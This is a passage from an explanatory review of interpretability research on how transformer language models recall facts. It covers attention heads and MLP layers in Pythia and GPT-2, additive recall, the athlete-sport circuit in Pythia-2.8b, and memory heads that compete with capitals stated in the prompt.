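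Some of the mappings Geva and colleagues found are not facts about the subject. For the seventeenth-century theologian Philippus van Limborch, one head maps "van" to "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam". Amsterdam is the right answer, but the head would promote it for anyone with "van" in their name. This knowledge about Dutch names resembles the shortcuts Saynova and colleagues identified in the same set of prompts.

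Some evidence does suggest that heads store part of the mapping from subjects to attributes. Many extractions still worked when Geva and colleagues gave later layers an early version of the subject's vector, and head L9H8 in GPT-2 small can produce some capitals from raw embeddings. Heads therefore probably store part of the mapping for common single-token subjects such as countries, but mostly translate information already in the subject's vector for a subject like Beats Music, whose name the model must first assemble from several tokens.

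One could distinguish the two more directly by replacing the Paris direction in France's vector with the Rome direction and leaving the rest unchanged. A head that translates should then write "Rome", while one that stores the capital under the identity of France should still write "Paris". However, it is hard to find a direction that represents Rome as an attribute and nothing else, especially if the model stores capitals and countries in overlapping directions.

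The same question applies to QK matrices. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. In some heads, pairing banana with yellow raised the attention score and pairing it with red lowered it. Other heads did the opposite. They saw no clear evidence that the model first recalls a banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question. The association could therefore be in the QK weights, or the vector at "banana" could already contain yellow.

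Luger and colleagues checked what the input vectors already contained for a head that links countries and cities. In 98% of 185 test sentences, the head attended more from a country to a foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The query for a country and the keys for its own cities have an average cosine similarity of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. Before the head's weights act on them, the vectors for a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17. So earlier layers or the embeddings had already linked each city to its country, and the head's weights strengthen that link and reverse its sign.

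## Does the relation select one attribute, or do separate signals add up?

A head that extracts both countries and cities from the Colosseum's vector raises the score of "Rome" even when the prompt asks for the country. Geva and colleagues describe a process that would prevent most such errors, in which the last token queries the subject and the relation determines which attribute the heads extract. Chughtai and colleagues argue that the model mostly doesn't prevent these errors but still answers correctly through what they call additive recall. On their account, some heads raise the scores of many attributes of the Colosseum, other components raise the scores of many countries, and "Italy" scores highest because it is in both groups.

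### Prompts with two lists of wrong answers

Chughtai and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b. They wrote 106 prompts by hand for ten relations, in the form "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They kept a prompt only if the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens, and it usually ranked first. Existing datasets didn't suit them because each pair of subject and relation had to allow only one answer. "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, allows both "Paris" and "France". They also avoided answers that the model could copy from the subject, such as "Sydney" for the Sydney Opera House. These requirements kept the dataset small and limited it mostly to clear categories such as sports, countries and cities.

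The researchers also compiled two lists of wrong answers for each prompt. One contains other attributes of the subject, such as "Rome" and "ruins" for the Colosseum, and the other contains other possible answers to the relation, such as "Albania" and "Egypt". Many studies measure only how much higher the right answer scores than a wrong answer of the same type. If the measure is Italy's score minus Spain's, a component that raises every country equally doesn't change it, so the researcher won't notice that component.

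### Attribution by source token

A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its direct effect on an answer is also a sum over positions. Grouping the terms gives two numbers for each head and answer $a$:

$$D_{\text{subj}}(a) = \sum_{j \in \text{subject}} \alpha_j\, x_j W_{OV}\, u_a \qquad\quad D_{\text{rel}}(a) = \sum_{j \in \text{relation}} \alpha_j\, x_j W_{OV}\, u_a$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention from the last token to position $j$, and $u_a$ is the output matrix's column for $a$. Ordinary direct logit attribution gives only the total over positions, so it can't distinguish between a head that adds 1.3 to the logit for "Italy", all of it from "Colosseum", and a head that adds 1 from "Colosseum" and 0.3 from "country".

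Chughtai and colleagues averaged both numbers for the right answer over all prompts with the same relation. They call a head a subject head for that relation if its average from the subject is more than ten times its average from the relation, and a relation head if the reverse is true. All other heads are mixed. The researchers acknowledge that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary and that the mixed category has fuzzy boundaries.

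### What each kind of component contributes

Subject heads attend mainly to the subject and raise particular kinds of attribute, such as places (L17H2) or basketball (L22H17). L22H17 attends to basketball players whatever the relation, so it raises "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. It would explain why a model's top tokens often include wrong answers that are true of the subject.

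Relation heads attend mainly to the relation words and promote many possible answers, largely regardless of the subject. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the most important relation head for countries ranks "territory", "territories", "countries" and "country" highest, followed by "England", with "France" eleventh. One relation head, L13H31, is important for both countries and sports. Across 10,000 other factual prompts, it mostly promoted words about location, and the researchers suggest that it promotes sports because "basketball" can also begin the name of a place, as in "basketball stadium".

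Mixed heads get substantial contributions from both the subject and the relation words. For the Colosseum, L23H22 adds 0.96 to "Italy" from the subject and 0.30 from the relation words. The MLP layers at the last token act more like relation heads. For the Eiffel Tower, their combined output favours "Niger", "Georgia" and the start of "Burkina Faso", and "France" isn't in the top 50.

Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. The proportions vary by relation, and for "plays the sport of", seven of the top ten heads were mixed. Subject heads supplied 18% of the contributions to the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lower the logit. In the models that Yan and Jia studied, most heads promoted some tokens and suppressed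 others, so counting only positive contributions gives an incomplete account of what heads do.

### The Colosseum with invented scores

Suppose that the subject heads together add 2 to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads together add 2 to "Italy" and "Spain".

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

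If these were the only three candidates, the subject heads alone would give "Italy" a probability of 47%, tied with "Rome", and the relation heads alone would give it 47%, tied with "Spain". Adding the two sets of scores would give it 79%, and doubling every score would raise that to 96%. A model can therefore raise the scores of "Rome" and "Spain" a little and still favor "Italy", as long as it raises the score of "Italy" more.

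Pythia's actual ranking for this prompt looks much like the invented one. "Italy" is first, "Albania" is second and "Rome" is third.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the general idea with a network that has to recognise numbers divisible by six. The network could memorise these numbers. Alternatively, it could start at −1.5, add 1 if the number is divisible by two, add 1 if it is divisible by three, and answer "yes" if the total is positive. The total is 0.5 for 12 and −0.5 for 4. No part of this second network represents divisibility by six. The researchers speculate that models tend to use such sums because adding separate signals takes fewer successive steps than a single circuit that does the whole task.

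### Does the evidence meet the three conditions?

Chughtai and colleagues say a model produces an answer additively if several components independently make a positive direct contribution to the right answer, these components raise the logits of clearly different sets of tokens, and their contributions reinforce each other on the right answer. The right answer needn't rank first in any single contribution.

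The evidence is strongest for the claim that the components differ. When the subject is the Colosseum, head L17H2 promotes Italian places, while relation heads and MLP layers promote many countries unrelated to it.

The contributions also reinforce each other, sometimes within one head. For Michael Jordan's sport, the subject contributes 0.40 to "basketball" through mixed head L22H15. Through the same head, the relation words contribute 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball", so they alone would rank "games" first. In total, "basketball" leads 1.43 to 1.35.

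To test whether the contributions matter, the researchers removed each group's direct effect on the output. They left its effects on later components in place, because those components might otherwise have compensated for the removal. The table shows how much the loss increased. A higher loss means the model gave the right answer a lower probability.

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
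|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Is a product by the company of | 112% | 578% | 146% | 249% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

For countries, removing the relation heads raised the loss from 0.51 to about 4.1, which corresponds to the answer's probability falling from about 60% to under 2%. All four groups mattered in all eight relations reported, but to very different degrees, with subject heads mattering little for sports and relation heads little for nutrients.

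Whether the contributions are independent is much less clear. In a strictly additive model, the score of answer $a$ for subject $s$ and relation $r$ would be a sum of two separate terms:

$$\text{score}(s, r, a) = f(s, a) + g(r, a)$$

A head's output is a sum over source tokens, so attribution by source token always splits its effect into a part from the subject and a part from the relation words. This holds even if the relation determines how strongly the head attends to the subject. The split therefore cannot show that the part from the subject is independent of the relation.

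### What selective querying predicts

If separate signals add up, subject heads should contribute about as much to "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country as when it asks for his sport. They should contribute much less on the country prompt if the relation selects the attribute. The additive account also requires something to raise the scores of countries in general, which a perfectly selective query wouldn't need to extract "Italy".

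In Pythia-2.8b, L22H17 fits the additive account, but L17H2's attention to Jordan depends on the question, as selective querying predicts. Heads like L17H2 seem to be rare, though it is unclear whether the unexplained variation in other subject heads' attention helps select the attribute. It is easier to establish that relation heads promote countries in general, since removing their direct effect does so much damage.

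Other evidence fits both accounts. Geva and colleagues found fewer extraction events after blocking the non-subject tokens. This could mean either that attention no longer selected the answer or that the relation no longer added to the signal for the answer.

Chughtai and colleagues also swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts with the same relation and different subjects. For example, these heads could supply their output for Tom Brady while the model processed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". If the heads carried information about the athlete, the model should have done worse, but on average it did not. For countries, the answer's probability also stayed about as high, but its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly.

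This is good evidence that the relation heads in Pythia-2.8b depend little on the subject, but it fits both accounts. In the account of Geva and colleagues, the relation also reaches the last token before the subject does, so heads that carry the relation should not depend on the subject there either. A more informative swap would keep the subject and change the relation, for example by inserting the subject heads' outputs from "Michael Jordan is from the country of" into "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". If the model still answered "basketball" with the same confidence, the subject heads would not need information about the relation.

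The same relation head could also serve both processes. L13H31 is in layer 13, so what it writes at the last token is part of the vector from which L17H2, in layer 17, computes its query. Direct logit attribution measures how much L13H31 directly raises country names, but not any effect it has on where a later head attends. Relation heads promote words such as "country" and "city", which resemble the words promoted by the heads that Yang and colleagues identified as carrying the task. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors had almost no effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later components normally act on this kind of signal.

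### Facts that separate signals cannot settle

A strictly additive model cannot get some combinations of facts right. Albert Einstein was born in Germany and died in the United States, so Germany must score higher than the United States for "was born in the country of" and lower for "died in the country of". Einstein's own contribution $f$ is the same in both prompts, so the relation's contribution $g$ must favour Germany over the United States more for "born" than for "died".

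If someone was born in the United States and died in Germany, the same reasoning requires $g$ to favour Germany over the United States less for "born" than for "died". No set of scores can meet both requirements. A model that answers all four questions correctly must therefore let the subject and the relation interact, whether through attention, the relation words or an MLP layer.

The prompts in the Pythia experiments rarely raise this problem. The Eiffel Tower has one city, one country and one continent, so a push towards countries is enough to separate "France" from "Paris". The results may therefore overstate how far addition can go on facts in general. (Chughtai and colleagues claim that models recall facts primarily by addition, not entirely, so a few interactions would not refute them.)

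Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that a model with a single, large enough attention layer can recall every fact by adding separate signals, provided no two relations share an answer. In their construction, the layer maps the subject to the sum of all answers for that subject, and the relation to the sum of all answers for that relation. The right answer scores highest because it is the only one in both sums. The heads pick out the subject and relation from among irrelevant tokens, but the relation doesn't change what they extract from the subject.

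Nichani and colleagues also prove that a model can recall every fact without adding up lists of answers. Attention passes on the identities of the subject and the relation, and an MLP layer maps each combination to its answer. In Ravfogel and colleagues' construction, which has one head per relation, attention itself selects the attribute. The architecture therefore permits all three solutions, and only experiments can show which one a trained model uses.

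The theory may explain why relation heads form. In a simplified model with many more subjects than relations, Nichani and colleagues prove that training goes through a stage in which the model uses only the relation. If asked for the capital of France, it names a random country's capital. They saw the same stage when they trained a single ordinary attention head on invented facts. A signal that raises the score of every capital is useful before the model has learned anything about France. Pythia's relation heads could be a remnant of this stage, but none of these studies checked whether they are.

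### Later tests

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how an 18-layer language model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", which it predicts with 65% confidence. They replaced the MLP layers with an approximation made of interpretable features, traced how these features affect each other and the output, and found two parallel paths. One path leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other leads from "Michael Jordan" to features that raise the score of basketball and lower that of football. Suppressing the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the score of "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other path.

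This evidence for addition is limited because the method can't detect selection through attention. Ameisen and colleagues held the attention weights at their original values, both when tracing the paths and when suppressing features. Suppose the word "sport" normally makes a head attend more to "Jordan". With the weights fixed, the head would still attend just as much to "Jordan" after the researchers suppressed the "sport" features, so the two paths would look separate.

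Niwa and colleagues examined attention in their four models by changing either the relation or the year in prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". In every layer of all four models, changing the relation altered which heads attended to the subject far more than changing the year did. They then selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the relation, and removed what these heads took from the last subject token. This changed the model's top answer in 52 to 67% of prompts, compared with 8 to 12% when they did the same to random heads from the same layers with contributions of similar size.

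These heads clearly matter, and their attention depends on the relation, as selective querying requires. But the experiment removes their entire contribution, so it doesn't show that the shift in attention selects the answer. A stricter test would keep the heads in place and replace their attention weights with those from a prompt with a different relation.

The models are also larger than Pythia-2.8b, which may matter. Chughtai and colleagues also found all three kinds of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. But in Pythia-6.9B, the most important relation head for sports picks up each athlete's sport from the relation words. The ten-to-one rule still classes it as a relation head, because the rule is based on the position a head reads from, not where the information originated. The researchers call this result preliminary and expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits.

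The knockout tests showed that even in Pythia-2.8b, the relation words sometimes carry information about the subject. For some relations, the indirect effects of some MLP layers also depend on the subject, and Chughtai and colleagues do not explain this.

Niwa and colleagues measured additivity directly, but for the year. The year can affect the answer through the subject's vector or through the last token's attention to the year. They opened each route alone, then both together, and measured how much the right answer's lead over a wrong one grew. In three models, the two separate gains added up to within 5% of the joint gain. In the fourth, they fell 7% short. The wrong answer was always correct for another year, such as "Juventus" instead of "Real Madrid", so any general push towards football clubs cancels out. The result shows that two routes for the same information can add up almost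 exactly, but it leaves open whether signals from the subject and the relation do.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* treats additive recall as a refinement of the three-stage account and uses a similar split by source token. It splits a classifier's decisions instead of the model's answers, so it doesn't test additivity either.

The evidence for something like a query is clearer for facts stated in the prompt. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and asked what one person eats. Changing the question from the first fact to the second shifted the last token's vector in much the same direction in every list. Zhou averaged this shift over many lists and added it while a model processed a new list of four facts, with different names and foods. Using such shifts between all pairs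 of positions made the model answer with the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked.

The added vector must have changed what the model read from the prompt, because it came from lists that didn't contain the new answer and so couldn't have raised that answer's score directly. A model might still use a query to find a fact in a sentence it has just read, but add up separate signals to recall a fact stored in its parameters, where there is no list of sentences for a query to point to.

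## How does a small language model recall which sport an athlete plays?

Most of the experiments described so far cover several relations. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied only one, in one model, Pythia-2.8b, and tried to explain every step from an athlete's name to their sport. They largely explained how attention heads read out the sport, but not how MLP layers look it up.

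### Why athletes?

The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to understand superposition, the use of overlapping combinations of neurons for different features. They expected to find it in facts about people. "Adam" and "Smith" each occur in the names of many unrelated people, so the model can't store facts about Adam Smith at either token and has to detect the combination. Hundreds of athletes also share the same sport, which made it easier to look for patterns.

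A typical prompt is the line "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The possible answers are baseball, basketball and (American) football. The golf example improved the model's performance considerably and did not favour any of the three. Without it, Pythia gave a lot of probability to "his" and "her". The Google DeepMind team suspects that the example raises the scores of all sports, much like the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues describe.

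The team started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. They set this threshold to exclude lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random for 1,000 athletes it didn't know would still be right for about 333 of them. The full model is therefore right for every athlete in the set, and the accuracies below are shares of facts that it recalls with some confidence.

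Pythia-2.8b has 32 layers, numbered from 0. In the researchers' account, heads in layers 0 and 1 combine the parts of the name at the last subject token, "Jordan". MLP layers 2 to 6 then look up the athlete and add the sport at the same position. From layer 16 on, a few heads at the last token, "of", read the sport from "Jordan". The steps in layers 0 to 6 are a more detailed version of subject enrichment, and the last step is attribute extraction.

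### The head that reads the sport

To find the extraction heads, the researchers replaced one component's output at the last token with its output from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. For example, in a prompt about Tim Duncan, a basketball player, they would replace a head's output with its output from a prompt about George Brett, who played baseball. The replacement affected only the direct path to the output layer. They then measured how much the lead of "basketball" over "baseball" shrank.

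Only a few components had a noticeable effect. The six most important heads attended mostly to the last subject token. Otherwise they tended to attend to the start of the text or the line break, which seem to be their default positions.

At the last token, the most important head, L16H20, attends to "Duncan" and directly raises the score of "basketball". At "Duncan", it also attends to its own position and adds the sport it extracts to the vector there. The other five heads get much of their effect from reading this addition. AutoCircuit's *Sports players official*, a version of the circuit in code, lists them as L21H9, L22H17, L22H15, L17H30 and L19H24. L19H24 is consistently important only for baseball players, and L22H17 only for basketball players and some baseball players.

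Because the head's OV matrix is a fixed linear map, the team could build a three-way classifier from the model's own weights:

$$\text{scores} = (x - \bar{x})\, W_{OV}\, \big[\,u_{\text{baseball}} \;\; u_{\text{basketball}} \;\; u_{\text{football}}\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the vector at the last subject token, $\bar{x}$ is its average over the athletes, and the three $u$ are the output matrix's columns for the sports. The classifier chooses the sport with the highest score. When the researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onward with this classifier, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Part of the loss arises because the classifier always uses the last subject token, whereas L16H20 attends to an earlier part of the name for some athletes. The model may have identified these athletes before the end of their names.

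Despite the 98% figure, the other heads seem to contribute, mostly by strengthening the signal from L16H20. This raises the probability of the right sport but rarely changes which sport ranks first.

### Using the head as a probe

The vectors at all layers have the same size, so the classifier can also probe earlier layers. It identifies about 90% of the athletes' sports by layer 6 and improves little after layer 8. The sport is therefore present at "Jordan" about ten layers before L16H20 reads it.

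For most athletes, the MLP layers supply the knowledge of the sport, and L16H20 translates it into a word rather than storing the fact itself. The vector that enters layer 2 contains the parts of the name but represents the sport poorly. Four or five MLP layers later, the weights of L16H20 can extract the sport from the vector.

The usual alternative is to train a probe on labelled athletes, which the team did for much of the project. This is quicker, but a trained probe can overfit and uses up data that the researchers may need for other tests. A probe made from a head's weights needs no labels for training, and its role in the model is clearer. If researchers skipped the search for important heads and tried every head as a probe, one of the roughly one thousand heads in Pythia-2.8b could do well by chance. Many heads also copy whatever they attend to, so they can make good probes for information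 they don't normally handle.

Like the logit lens, the probe may miss information in early layers, because L16H20 normally reads vectors from layer 16.

Probing layer by layer helps distinguish components that introduce the sport from those that amplify it. MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 contribute strongly to what L16H20 reads, but the team thinks they mostly amplify the sport rather than look it up, because it is already readable at layer 6.

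### Removing parts of the model

After replacing the later layers with the probe, the researchers simplified the rest of the model step by step. They tested whether the model needs the words before the name by giving it only a start marker and the name, such as "George Brett". They removed attention layers and MLP layers by replacing their outputs with averages over the athletes. The table shows the probe's accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing.

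| What the model uses | Probe after layer 6 | Probe after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, all components | about 90% | 98% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 on | 85% | 94% |
| Same, without MLP layer 1 | 81% | 90% |

Removing only the context reduced accuracy only slightly, so the model evidently looks up an athlete's sport whether or not the text has mentioned sports. Context does have some effect on early layers when the model processes ordinary text. Nanda and colleagues compared vectors computed from the full text with vectors computed from only the last few tokens. Even at layer 0, the average cosine similarity was often below 0.95, though above 0.9.

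Removing attention from layer 2 onward also did little damage, but removing attention layer 0 or 1 did severe damage, as we would expect if those two layers assemble the name and the MLP layers do the rest.

MLP layer 1 may have a different function. The Google DeepMind team found signs that it helps the extraction heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete, and so whether to attend to it. In attention terms, the layer would matter for the key but not for the value. The accuracies in the table don't measure this effect, because the probe reads the name regardless of where any head attends.

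For names of two tokens, the team simplified the first step further. In Pythia, the attention and MLP parts of a layer work in parallel, so MLP layer 0 receives only the embedding of the current token and in effect serves as a second embedding table. If one also fixes the attention weights in layers 0 and 1 at their averages, the vector that enters the lookup is a sum:

$$x = f_{\text{Michael}} + l_{\text{Jordan}} + c$$

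The vector $f$ depends only on the first name, $l$ only on the surname, and $c$ is constant. First names and surnames have separate tables of vectors, so the model can tell the first name "Duncan" from the surname "Duncan". Fixing the attention weights had little further effect on accuracy.

What remains is a model of five MLP layers that takes this sum as input and gives the sport through L16H20's probe. It is right for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set with two-token names. (The 81% in the table also covers longer names, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

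### Why the name's parts are not enough

Like an OV matrix, a linear probe on this sum can't respond to a combination of names. Its basketball scores always satisfy

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If the probe gives high scores to the two real players, it must also give a high score to at least one of the invented names. A probe trained on the sums reached about 50% accuracy, which is better than guessing because some names suggest a sport on their own. To do much better, the MLP layers have to respond to combinations of names. The researchers tested two hypotheses about how the layers do this.

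### Does each neuron recognise whole names?

In what the researchers call single-step detokenization, a neuron responds to a whole name, as in Sanderson and Sun's example, and directly outputs all the facts the model has stored about that person. The model wouldn't need a separate neuron for each athlete. A neuron could respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, although it would then also respond to "Tim Jordan" and promote facts about both players. If each athlete activates a different set of neurons, the right facts add up across those neurons and the wrong ones mostly cancel out.

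This hypothesis implies that the five MLP layers work side by side without using each other's results. But when the team replaced what one MLP layer passes to another with an average, performance dropped significantly, especially for connections from layer 2. This is fairly weak evidence against the hypothesis, because layer 2 might only transform every name in the same fixed way, and later layers might depend on that transformation.

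The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for everything the model knows about an athlete. The Google DeepMind researchers tested this with nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his sport, his draft year, his shirt number and the film *Space Jam*. They removed the neurons at "Jordan" one at a time and measured the effect on each answer. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost uncorrelated with its effect on another. Only the effects on his draft year (1984) and the year he played at the Olympics (1992) were moderately correlated, perhaps because both answers are years.

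Finally, the neurons that pass the sport to L16H20 should themselves combine the first name and surname. To test this, the team defined the non-linear excess of a neuron's activation $a$:

$$E = a(\text{Michael Jordan}) - a(\text{other Jordans}) - a(\text{other Michaels}) + a(\text{neither name})$$

Each of the last three terms is an average over many names. If the neuron only adds a contribution from "Michael" to one from "Jordan", the excess is zero. If it outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else, the excess is 1. The researchers measured how much of the excess arises inside each neuron by comparing the excess before and after the neuron's nonlinear function.

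For the median athlete, the neurons' own nonlinear functions accounted for only about 23% of the excess that reached L16H20's probe. Much of the combining must therefore happen in earlier neurons. The calculation involved many subjective choices, and the researchers warn against relying on it too heavily. Together with the Michael Jordan test, though, it is good evidence against the hypothesis.

### Do early layers scramble the name first?

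In the alternative, which the researchers call hash and lookup, early MLP layers would turn each name into a nearly unique code, so that the code for "Michael Jordan" no longer resembles the codes for other Michaels. Later layers would match the codes to sports. A single neuron could then respond to the codes of many baseball players without also responding to names that combine one player's first name with another's surname.

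The strong version of the hypothesis, that early layers only produce such codes, is false. If it were true, these layers would contain no usable information about the sport, and a probe's accuracy would stay low and then jump. The accuracy of trained probes instead rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5. Pure hashing should also treat famous and unknown names alike, but MLP outputs were larger for known names, even in layer 1.

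A weaker version, in which early layers scramble names but also add some information about the sport, is harder to test. The team compared the average MLP output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with the average for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The two averages would be identical if the layer were linear. They scaled the distance between the averages so that 1 means the swapped names differ from the real ones as much as arbitrary unknown names do. This distance was 0.6 to 0.7 in most of the five layers, but only 0.2 to 0.4 when they randomly shuffled the layers' weights.

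Training apparently made these layers better at separating names that share a part. That is compatible with partial hashing, but the layers may do other things too. The researchers consider the weaker version plausible and couldn't find a good way to refute it.

### A neuron for baseball

Neuron 6045 in layer 5 has a recognisable role. It is more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which corresponds to the probability of "baseball" falling from about 85% to 75%. This is a large effect for one neuron, but "baseball" remains the likely answer.

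The neuron partly amplifies information that earlier layers have already added, since its input weights are similar to the direction it writes. When the researchers removed the directions associated with baseball from its input weights, it still ranked the baseball player higher 83% of the time, so it seems to do more than amplify. It also responded to text unrelated to baseball, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

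In another test, the team removed from each athlete's vector everything in the span of the other athletes' vectors, about 1,500 of them. The neuron could still distinguish baseball players, with a score of about 60% where chance is 50%. The researchers later realised that a shared baseball direction could explain this result, which had first seemed to show that the neuron recognises individual players. If every baseball player's vector is that shared direction plus a lot of noise, the other athletes' vectors may not fully capture the direction, and some of it survives the removal.

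The lookup of each athlete's sport is distributed across many neurons in five layers, and a typical neuron contributes to the lookup for many athletes. The five layers have about 50,000 neurons, and the researchers found no small group that accounts for the result. This is the main reason they could explain extraction but not lookup. Extraction depends mostly on six attention heads, whose outputs can be read as words and whose effects are linear once we know where they attend. In the lookup, the effect of one neuron depends on the nonlinear functions of neurons in later layers, so researchers can't explain the neurons one by one and add up the results.

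### Do memorised facts leave any structure to find?

The Google DeepMind team argues that the difficulty may come from the task as well as the methods. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team. Athletes do share some features, such as the first name George, but these are little help in predicting their sport. An image classifier, by contrast, can use features that many images share, such as edges, and researchers can look for these in its intermediate layers. If no shared feature helps with recalling an athlete's sport, there is no reason to expect the intermediate layers to represent anything more meaningful than arbitrary combinations of individual athletes.

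For a fixed list of athletes, a table of activations (such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge) describes any neuron exactly. Each layer adds together many such tables, and training adjusts them until the right sport gets the highest score. This description is accurate but hardly more informative than a list of the answers. The researchers also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels. They knew all the data for these networks, but found them no easier to interpret.

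This argument is persuasive about meaningful intermediate concepts, but it doesn't rule out regularities in how the computation is organised. The team itself suggests that each neuron might be a weak, independent classifier whose errors average out. Recalling an athlete's sport also isn't purely a matter of memory, since the cultural origin of a name may be a clue, and the 50% accuracy on the sums shows that a name's parts carry some information. The model should have some structure for such rules of thumb, even if it has none for the exceptions.

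Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, avoid the problem by using a formula to set the weights of MLP layers so that they store a chosen set of facts. They therefore know exactly how these layers store the facts, which shows that a fact-storing MLP can be fully understandable. However, a trained MLP may store its facts in another way.

### Later tests on the same task

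Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the circuit by keeping its connections intact and replacing all others. The circuit got 0% of the answers right when the replacements came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, but it did much better when the replacements were averages.

The 0% is less damaging than it looks. Suppose the prompt is about Phil Simms, a football player, and every connection outside the circuit carries information about Babe Ruth. The circuit then has to overcome evidence for baseball, whereas averages favour no particular athlete. Miller and colleagues say the result doesn't refute the original account, which aimed to locate the lookup, not to list every component involved. AutoCircuit also notes that the exact set of connections is somewhat ambiguous. Still, the test shows that components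 outside the circuit can carry enough information about the sport to change the answer, and that the accuracies in the table depend on using averages.

Researchers at Anthropic tried similar prompts in 2024, using features learned from a model's internal vectors. They report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that features that respond to the ends of names mattered for Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth but not for Serena Williams. They suspected that the model associates tennis with "Serena" alone, and changed several athletes' surnames to "Smith" as a test. The behaviour of one of these name features corresponded exactly to whether the predicted sport stayed the same. So the model may need the full name for some athletes and only the first name for others, a difference that an average over 1,500 athletes can hide.

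About a year after the study, Nanda called its results "fairly negative" and recommended other approaches, such as transcoders, which approximate MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues later used this kind of approximation on the Michael Jordan prompt. Nanda still considered the circuit analysis one of the most trustworthy studies of factual recall, while admitting to bias, but thought that the project had taken too long and that little work had built on it. The original write-up estimates that the project took six to seven months of full-time work. It recommends treating the early layers as a black box and studying how later layers use the attributes that the early layers produce.

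### What three possible answers can show

Choosing among three sports is an easy test. Guessing gives 33% accuracy, so 86% accuracy closes about 79% of the gap between guessing and perfect recall. The probe compares only the three sports with each other, so it can be right even if "hockey" or an unrelated word would score higher. To complete "Beats Music is owned by" correctly, a model has to score "Apple" above every other company, and the study doesn't test whether a single head could read out so many different answers.

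The small number of possible answers also makes the lookup harder to identify. Choosing among three sports takes at most 1.6 bits, so all 1,500 answers contain at most about 2,400 bits. The five MLP layers have roughly 260 million weights, and many different settings of them could produce the same answers. The researchers acknowledge that 1,500 facts are few compared with 50,000 neurons. A larger set of facts with more varied answers would rule out more hypotheses.

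Every prompt is also about the athlete's sport, so the study can show where the model represents the sport and which heads read it, but not whether the words "plays the sport of" make L16H20 attend to the athlete. Nanda and colleagues expect models to recall other facts about a named person or thing in a similar way, but are less confident about facts that take several steps to recall.

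## What happens in these heads when the prompt contradicts the stored fact?

Nanda and colleagues' prompts never state the athlete's sport, so the model has to recall it. Other researchers have put a false answer in the prompt, for example "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. The model can recall "Warsaw" from its parameters or copy "London" from the prompt, and the two answers compete at the last token. Researchers can then look for attention heads that favour one answer over the other, change those heads, and check whether the model's answer changes.

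### Scaling one head in Pythia-1.4b

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts that contradict the stored fact. Pythia-1.4b gave the true capital in 43% of cases and the capital from the prompt in 26%. It gave the true capital more often for countries that are common in its training data, and larger models gave it more often than smaller ones.

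To find the responsible heads, they used direct logit attribution and subtracted the stated answer's score from the true answer's:

$$D_h = \text{head}_h\,(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{London}})$$

A positive value means head $h$ favours "Warsaw". They computed this for all 384 heads on 200 prompts, then multiplied the output of the most promising heads by various factors. Head 7 in layer 15 (L15H7) had the strongest effect in favour of the true capital, so they called it the memory head. They called a head in layer 19 the in-context head because it favours the capital stated in the prompt.

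Multiplying the memory head's output by a negative number raised the share of answers giving the prompt's capital from 26% to 86% and lowered the share giving the true capital from 43% to 4%. Amplifying the head's output had a smaller effect, raising the share of true capitals only to 50%.

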